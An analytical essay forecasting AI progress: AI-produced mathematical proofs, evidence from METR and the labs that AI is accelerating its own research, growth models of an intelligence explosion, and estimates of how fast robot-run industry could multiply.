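The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its report *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of those surveyed, 76 percent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. DeepMind's 2026 report also describes a fairly broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for AGI, but it says developers may be able to add what is missing piece by piece. So the 76 percent could be right about scaling even if LLMs, with additions, eventually lead to AGI.

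Meanwhile, systems built on LLMs transformed mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

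On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve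 been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after Alpöge's release, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s.

Several sceptical predictions about AI and the Riemann hypothesis failed. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that in September 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the hypothesis. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate for a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

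A more technical argument fared no better. In 2023 LeCun argued that errors doom any system that writes one word at a time. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, an answer of $n$ steps is right with probability

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With one error per million lines, a 17-million-line proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right. This calculation assumes that nobody catches mistakes. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, the model needs on average $1/(1-e)$ attempts per step, where $e$ is the error rate per step, and the whole job takes only slightly longer than if the model never erred.

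Sceptics reply that such checkers are rare. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing, but stresses that it relied on Lean, on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Medicine, business and robotics have no equivalent of Lean. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, which didn't generalise to much else.

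The point about human guidance applies more to the Riemann proof than to the other results. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The chess comparison is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models have improved sharply at programming and computer security in the same year. The point about checking is much stronger, and Marcus's opponents partly agree with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be tested that way. A rocket engine can be, but each test requires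 a stand and fuel, and may destroy the engine.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a serious worry for mathematics, but it matters less for building things, since an alloy that nobody fully understands can still hold up a roof.

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. He now accepts that LLMs excel at mathematics and programming. But he said in Seoul in October that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in hours (reported in IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The objection about lasting memory also stands. The abstraction barrier is harder to judge. Moshkovitz's "alien craziness" sounds like a new concept, but it is one expert's first impression, and mathematics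 may be the field where a machine can invent concepts most easily, because it can test them entirely on a computer.

### Do the later steps need a new paradigm?

If Patel is right that AI research is about as checkable as mathematics, systems built on LLMs may be enough for much of the second step of the chain.

Multiplying physical production requires more, since robots must work for hours without dropping things. That may well require world models, which would take AI beyond LLMs in the strict sense. But world models already exist and are improving predictably with computing power, so this step doesn't depend on an unknown invention. Factory designers can also make the robots' work easier by putting every part in a fixed place, which isn't possible in a family kitchen.

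The farther machines are from Earth, the more independently they have to work. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so people on Earth could correct a mining robot's mistakes there. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and years to reach other stars. A self-replicating probe would have to cope with whatever it found, learn from its own failures and retain what it learned for decades. Continual learning is the least developed of the four candidates, so the case for needing a new paradigm is strongest for machine expansion to other stars and weakest for space industry near Earth.

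Language models could help to find that paradigm. Genewein and colleagues note that even systems short of AGI may speed up the search for their successors. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat faster AI research and the invention of the missing method as independent events, because the first would make the second much more likely.

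## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). But a single doubling falls well short of an intelligence explosion, in which each speed-up would cause the next.

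### When does the loop accelerate?

I. J. Good didn't consider how fast the gains might shrink as machines design better machines. A standard model from growth economics does:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work developers can get from a given set of chips. The left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, $E$ is research effort, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. With $\lambda = 0.8$, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 74 percent because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. With $\beta = 0.3$, each doubling of $A$ lowers the growth rate by 19 percent for the same effort.

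While people do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. If the workforce grows at rate $n$, software growth settles at $\lambda n/\beta$, and if hiring stops, software growth slows.

When AI does the research, $E$ rises with $A$. Suppose a laboratory whose software is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so that $E$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. The table uses $\lambda = 0.8$ and a first doubling that takes a year.

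| Doubling | Months needed if β = 0.3 | Months needed if β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 48 |

If AI does all the research, software becomes 32 times better in under three years with the lower $\beta$, but this takes more than 11 years with the higher one. So fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

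The shrinking doubling times in the middle column add up to about 41 months, at which point the formula gives infinity. Henry Adams's argument depended on doubling times that shrink like these, but his coal figures didn't show them. Real software has to reach some limit before then, because a chip can do only a limited amount of computation, and we can't tell from the model how far away that limit is.

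### Can experiments keep up?

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. Better software gives a laboratory more AI researchers but no more chips to run their experiments on.

To include this in the model, let effort be $E = L^{a}K^{1-a}$, where $L$ is research labour, $K$ is computing power, and $a$ is the weight of labour. If $K$ stays fixed while $L$ grows with $A$, progress accelerates only if $a\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, an explosion still happens if $a$ is 0.5 but not if $a$ is 0.3. If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, adding AI researchers stops helping once the chips are fully in use.

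Chips already seem to be scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to the affected experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

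Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI development without a shortage of computing power stopping it. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the objection, which he has seen economists endorse, but not a later bottleneck. That seems right, though his evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI companies have been adding chips throughout and an explosion driven by software alone would have to work with a fixed number.

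A related objection is that some improvements pay off only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the invented example of a design that might make training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations but 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Past progress that seemed to come from better software alone would then also have needed more chips. Davidson accepts the point but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably measure software progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about how companies measure it, and he asks them to publish the data.

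How much AI could speed up its own development also depends on what kind of research is needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public data and public training methods from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds for the largest models, AI that excels at designing neural networks would speed up the less important part of the work. But their biggest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, so the results would hardly reflect improvements that work only at larger scales.

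### Inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

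The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged the increase in speed to be "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

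METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

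Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public case for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based only on public models, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate.

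Still, METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR has also criticised weaker evidence from the same company, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that it could learn little from the survey because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

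In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the doubling. Anthropic might simply have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and in 2024 nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough.

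METR itself thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is about how much of it they explain. This should become easier to settle, because a delayed benefit from reasoning models would leave Anthropic with a faster but steady pace, while a feedback loop with $\lambda$ greater than $\beta$ would keep increasing that pace.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work, which is why OpenAI called its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent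 of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Researchers may learn which jobs suit agents and stop assigning the others, which would exaggerate the improvement. Or they may become more ambitious and assign harder jobs, which would hide some of it. OpenAI said in its September post that it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

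Ramez Naam, who thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong, compares these results with the tests behind such forecasts. The usual measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given probability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extrapolates from test scores and gets 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. He estimates about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the figure based on test scores is 133 times the first estimate and 177 times the second.

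The gap is striking, but 80 percent is a harsh standard for messy work. No agent could meet it if more than a fifth of the tasks people hand over are impossible. Naam discusses this objection himself. His comparison is a better reason to distrust the test-based forecasts than to think agents are useless, since researchers can still benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time if its failures are easy to spot.

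### The jump in pretraining loss

On November 22 OpenAI released another kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. This is a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss is better. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece grew about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after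 it.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that ordinary human research could explain the jump, though the obvious explanation is that AI began making pretraining research much faster. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have caught up quickly, using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. This fits Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this himself.

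Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stresses that the curve doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

The jump in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indexes of ability. METR hypothesized on December 5 that this is because models differ in how well they use a long answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a model taking a test can write pages of reasoning before it answers. For now, the record is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

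### Google's steady rate

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

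Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered his remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been talking about more recent work, or promoting it. But under the growth model, he and the October report could both be right. Improvements get harder as software gets better, so effort has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. If AI supplies that extra effort, it is a major factor in progress even though progress hasn't sped up.

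Something similar could explain how OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate without a visible break in the broader indexes. Suppose the tasks that researchers hand over make up 40 percent of their work, and agents complete 46 percent of that without using any human time. This saves about 18 percent of the total, so research goes about 1.2 times as fast. The 40 percent is invented, and the calculation ignores time spent checking the results, but a speed-up of that size would be easy to miss in noisy data. Faster coding also may not mean better ideas. In a LessWrong discussion of METR researcher Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, one commenter wrote that AI lets them test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

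The companies also differ. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google, or it may only appear to because of its late gain from reasoning models. The companies have published different measures covering different periods, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is real.

### What the measurements leave out

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that AI may have improved more slowly at work that is hard to verify, and would like more tests outside programming and mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor's test, in which agents wrote two AI papers, is a rare attempt to measure open-ended research.

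Choosing what to work on is even harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers increasingly give agents longer and more complex jobs, but according to its September post, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The usage figures don't show whether agents are bad at this or researchers prefer to do it themselves. The difference matters a great deal for the growth model, which lets $E$ rise freely with $A$. If people have to choose every research direction, their judgment becomes a bottleneck, just as computing power could.

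Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before METR's report, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Both changes are sensible. Agents that do more of the research each month are clearly closer to doing all of it, but they have made this progress while people were still involved and companies kept buying chips. Their progress therefore doesn't show whether $\lambda$ would exceed $\beta$ without human involvement or new chips.

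None of these measurements covers research outside software. The speed of that research depends largely on physical tests, so Anthropic's doubling can't simply be applied to the technologies needed for factories or spacecraft.

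## Could AI and robots multiply industry very fast?

Thinking alone doesn't build anything. AI might design a better power station in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to dig the foundations, pour the concrete and wait for it to set. If AI could do an almost unlimited amount of thinking and nothing else changed, the world would have more good designs than its workers and machines could build.

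Companies can buy more machines, but nobody can manufacture more workers to run them, as Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Robots could remove that limit if AI could control them well enough to do those jobs. Factories could then produce their own workforce, and most of their output could go into building more factories.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects AGI to be able to control robots with dexterity. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks the hardware is less of a problem, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. But his argument is partly true by definition, because an AI that couldn't learn to control a robot wouldn't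 count as AGI in his sense. If dexterity turns out to be hard, AGI as he defines it will arrive later.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phone cameras and other sensors, advises each one, and reorganises whole factories. This could start before anyone has a good robot. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

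- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold.

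That looks too high. The factors overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Twice as many workers also won't produce twice as much unless they have more machines, materials and power. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses a stricter measure, output per unit of all inputs. By that measure, a factory near the top of its industry produces only about 50 percent more than the average one, and he assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.

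Robots take over the physical work in Forethought's second stage. A network of factories makes both the parts and the machines that make them, so the network can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Factories that ran all night under better management would need less time. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

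The last stage is nanotechnology, whose tiny machines could copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. These animals show that physics permits fast copying, but robots would also have to build chip factories, which animals don't need.

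### A growth rate from input-output tables

Binder's estimate for robot factories is based on much more detailed data. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began recording what each industry buys from the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The American government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one owns.

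To see how such tables give a growth rate, imagine an economy with one all-purpose product. Each unit of yearly output uses up $a$ units as materials and energy and $d$ units to replace worn-out equipment, and it requires a stock of $k$ units of equipment. If labour is free and nobody consumes anything, everything left over becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{1 - a - d}{k}$$

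With the invented values $a = 0.5$, $d = 0.05$ and $k = 0.75$, $g$ is 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles every $\ln 2 / 0.6$, or about 1.2, years. With hundreds of industries, the condition becomes

$$x = (A + D + gB)\,x$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's output, $A$ the inputs industries use up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $B$ the equipment they need. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest $g$ that any mix of industries can sustain.

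Neither formula describes today's economy, because neither includes workers. New factories still need staff, so building them much faster than the workforce grows would be pointless. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. If AI can do the work, labour becomes another product that industry can make, in the form of robots and chips.

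In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with free labour and adds other costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Costs included so far | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and AI chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
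| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline figure of a doubling about every year is for an economy that runs day and night and reinvests everything. If people take a share of the output and factories keep today's hours, doubling would take three years. That would still be much faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

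To grow as fast as possible, the American economy would also have to raise machinery from about 1 percent of its output to 17 percent. Binder models this shift in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds that energy production would take about four years to double the first time, mostly because the United States makes so few of the machines that make other machines. The next doubling would take about two years.

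These figures assume that robots use the methods people used in 2017. In the third part, Binder lets the methods change. Robots don't need offices, and there is little reason to build machines that last 30 years in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would also become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one, which is an advantage once workers are cheap. With such changes, he estimates a doubling every four to eight months.

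### The robot that repays itself in six weeks

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are optimistic. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked half as fast as a person would need about 6,700 hours, or nine months, to pay for itself, which would still make it an excellent investment. The price is within reason. According to the market researcher IDC, as reported by CGTN (2026), manufacturers sold about 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025 for some $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each. But many of these were small. Of the 5,200 that the market leader, AgiBot, shipped, only 1,300 were full-size. The figures also don't show that a robot at that price can do a worker's whole job.

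Even if a robot earns back its price in six weeks, the number of robots may take longer to double, because owners can buy more only if factories have the capacity to make them. Forethought calculated a payback time of five months for a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people. It then raised its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years to account for building new factories, which would be enormously expensive to do in weeks. It lowered the estimate to about a year after accounting for cheap AI labour in construction.

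For the same reason, the price of robots matters less than one might expect. In the fastest-growing economy Binder models, making robots accounts for only 1.4 percent of output, while construction accounts for almost 20 percent. By his figures, though, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours, so he goes too far when he writes that it wouldn't affect growth significantly.

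### The energy limit

An economy can't grow faster than its power sources can repay the energy used to build them. Suppose a solar panel costs $E$ units of energy to make and yields $p$ units a day. If all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels $N$ grows like this:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{p}{E}N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N(t) = N_0\,e^{t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{E}{p}$$

If $T$ is the energy payback time, the number of panels doubles every $T \ln 2$, or about $0.69\,T$. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day has a payback time of 10 days, so the number of panels can double no faster than about every seven days. Doubling takes less time than payback because each new panel helps make others as soon as it is switched on.

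Using energy for anything other than panels slows this growth. If half goes to steelworks, factories and homes, the doubling time rises to 14 days. A delay between using the energy to make a panel and switching it on also slows growth. If the delay is 10 days, the growth rate satisfies $g = e^{-10g}/10$, which gives a doubling time of about 12 days even if all the energy goes into panels.

Real panels are much slower. Those in large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so their number could double every eight months at best. Engineers could reduce this time by designing panels to last one year instead of 25, since much of the material is there to protect them from decades of weather.

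This limit matters because oil would run short early. Binder calculates that building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. When he replaces fossil fuels with solar power and four-hour batteries, at the prices expected in 2030, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Even 18 months is optimistic. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. He also hasn't worked out how scarce resources would affect his estimate of four to eight months. A solar economy couldn't double in four months with today's panels, so the faster half of that range requires either fossil fuels or better technology.

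### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect growth to stall because of the tasks machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because total output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if their machines had kept improving.

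Binder replies that production can still grow a lot even if a few tasks can't be automated. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. This assumes that everyone can do the remaining task. If it takes ten years of training, production will reach its limit much sooner. The historical evidence supports both sides, because it shows that weak links hold growth back, but also that most growth came from automating more tasks, and AGI would automate a great many at once.

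Economists who assume that AI can do all the work reach conclusions closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that AI will eventually do all the work that is essential for growth. Output then grows as fast as computing power, with no singularity, even if AI also does the science. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, and the dispute is about how fast machines could make more of it.

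### Chips, permits and customers

Chip production may be the hardest thing to expand quickly. One reader of Binder's series thought doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could plausibly be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long waits by building more plants. He admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail.

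A small share of spending is weak evidence here, because a carmaker can't finish a car without its chips, even though they cost little compared with the car. The number of chips required is also very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate covers a factor of 10,000, but his pessimistic case allows for only ten times the central value. He expects AI to become cheaper to run, though, which would ease the shortage.

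Factories are also slow to build, which would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder finds that if new buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time with round-the-clock operation would rise from under 11 months to about 17 months.

Permits are harder to model, and in the third part of the series Binder assumes that AGI eliminates the time they take. AI can fill in an application in seconds, but it can't make a planning board approve a smelter. Binder argues that competition will discourage governments from blocking the robots. If one American state bans them, the factories will move to a neighbouring one, and if the United States bans them, China will gain a far larger industrial base. This is a good argument that a lasting worldwide ban is unlikely, but it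 is less convincing about delays, because governments sometimes give up an industrial advantage. Germany closed its nuclear power stations while France kept its own, though the profits at stake were much smaller than they would be with robots.

An industrial explosion also needs demand for its output, and another reader of the series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, a little over three doublings. Demand for ordinary goods could therefore support an industrial explosion for several years, provided people had the money to buy them. After that, growth would need demand from much larger projects, such as an arms race, vast amounts of computing, or self-replicating industry on the Moon. Space industry could therefore help sustain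 an industrial explosion as well as result from it.

### Possible or likely?

A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is the most important objection, and it is largely correct. Von Neumann's method calculates the fastest growth that a set of production techniques allows, which may be faster than owners, voters and governments would choose. Binder argues that competition would lead them to choose something close to the maximum, but the input-output tables don't measure competition.

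He acknowledges that the other big condition is full automation. Economists who predict slow growth, he writes, are implicitly predicting that it won't happen, and they may be right. But his calculation does rule out the common view that mining or construction times would keep growth at a few percent a year even if machines could do all the physical work. Someone who expects slow growth has to give another reason, such as regulation, or doubt that machines will be able to do all that work.

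*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive on their own. It reasonably concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Obstacles that are modest individually could also limit growth substantially when combined.

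### Robot production in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed movement, so they can't do the general work that an industrial explosion requires.

Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, from a tiny base, though estimates vary widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. IDC counted almost 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). An industry report covered by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments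 top 40,000 units*, put Chinese shipments alone at more than 40,000.

Forecasts for 2030 are closer together. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts that more than 510,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2030, which means shipments would double about once a year from 2025. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). In Binder's model of the changeover, more than 20 million robots are working about four years after full automation begins. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, but that is ten to thirty times what the market researchers expect.

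It is also unclear how many of the new robots do useful work. Counterpoint Research finds more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13 percent to manufacturing. The manufacturing share would be about 3,000 robots in half a year, while factories install more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year. But Smart Analytics Global says over 70 percent of the new robots went to industrial and commercial uses. The two figures could be consistent if "commercial" includes robots hired to perform at events.

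Tesla has the most ambitious plans. It has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and Elon Musk said customers could receive robots in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). The company wants to be able to make 1 million a year, and Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Tesla was building several hundred a week in September. At 500 a week, it would make 26,000 a year, and its target is nearly 40 times that.

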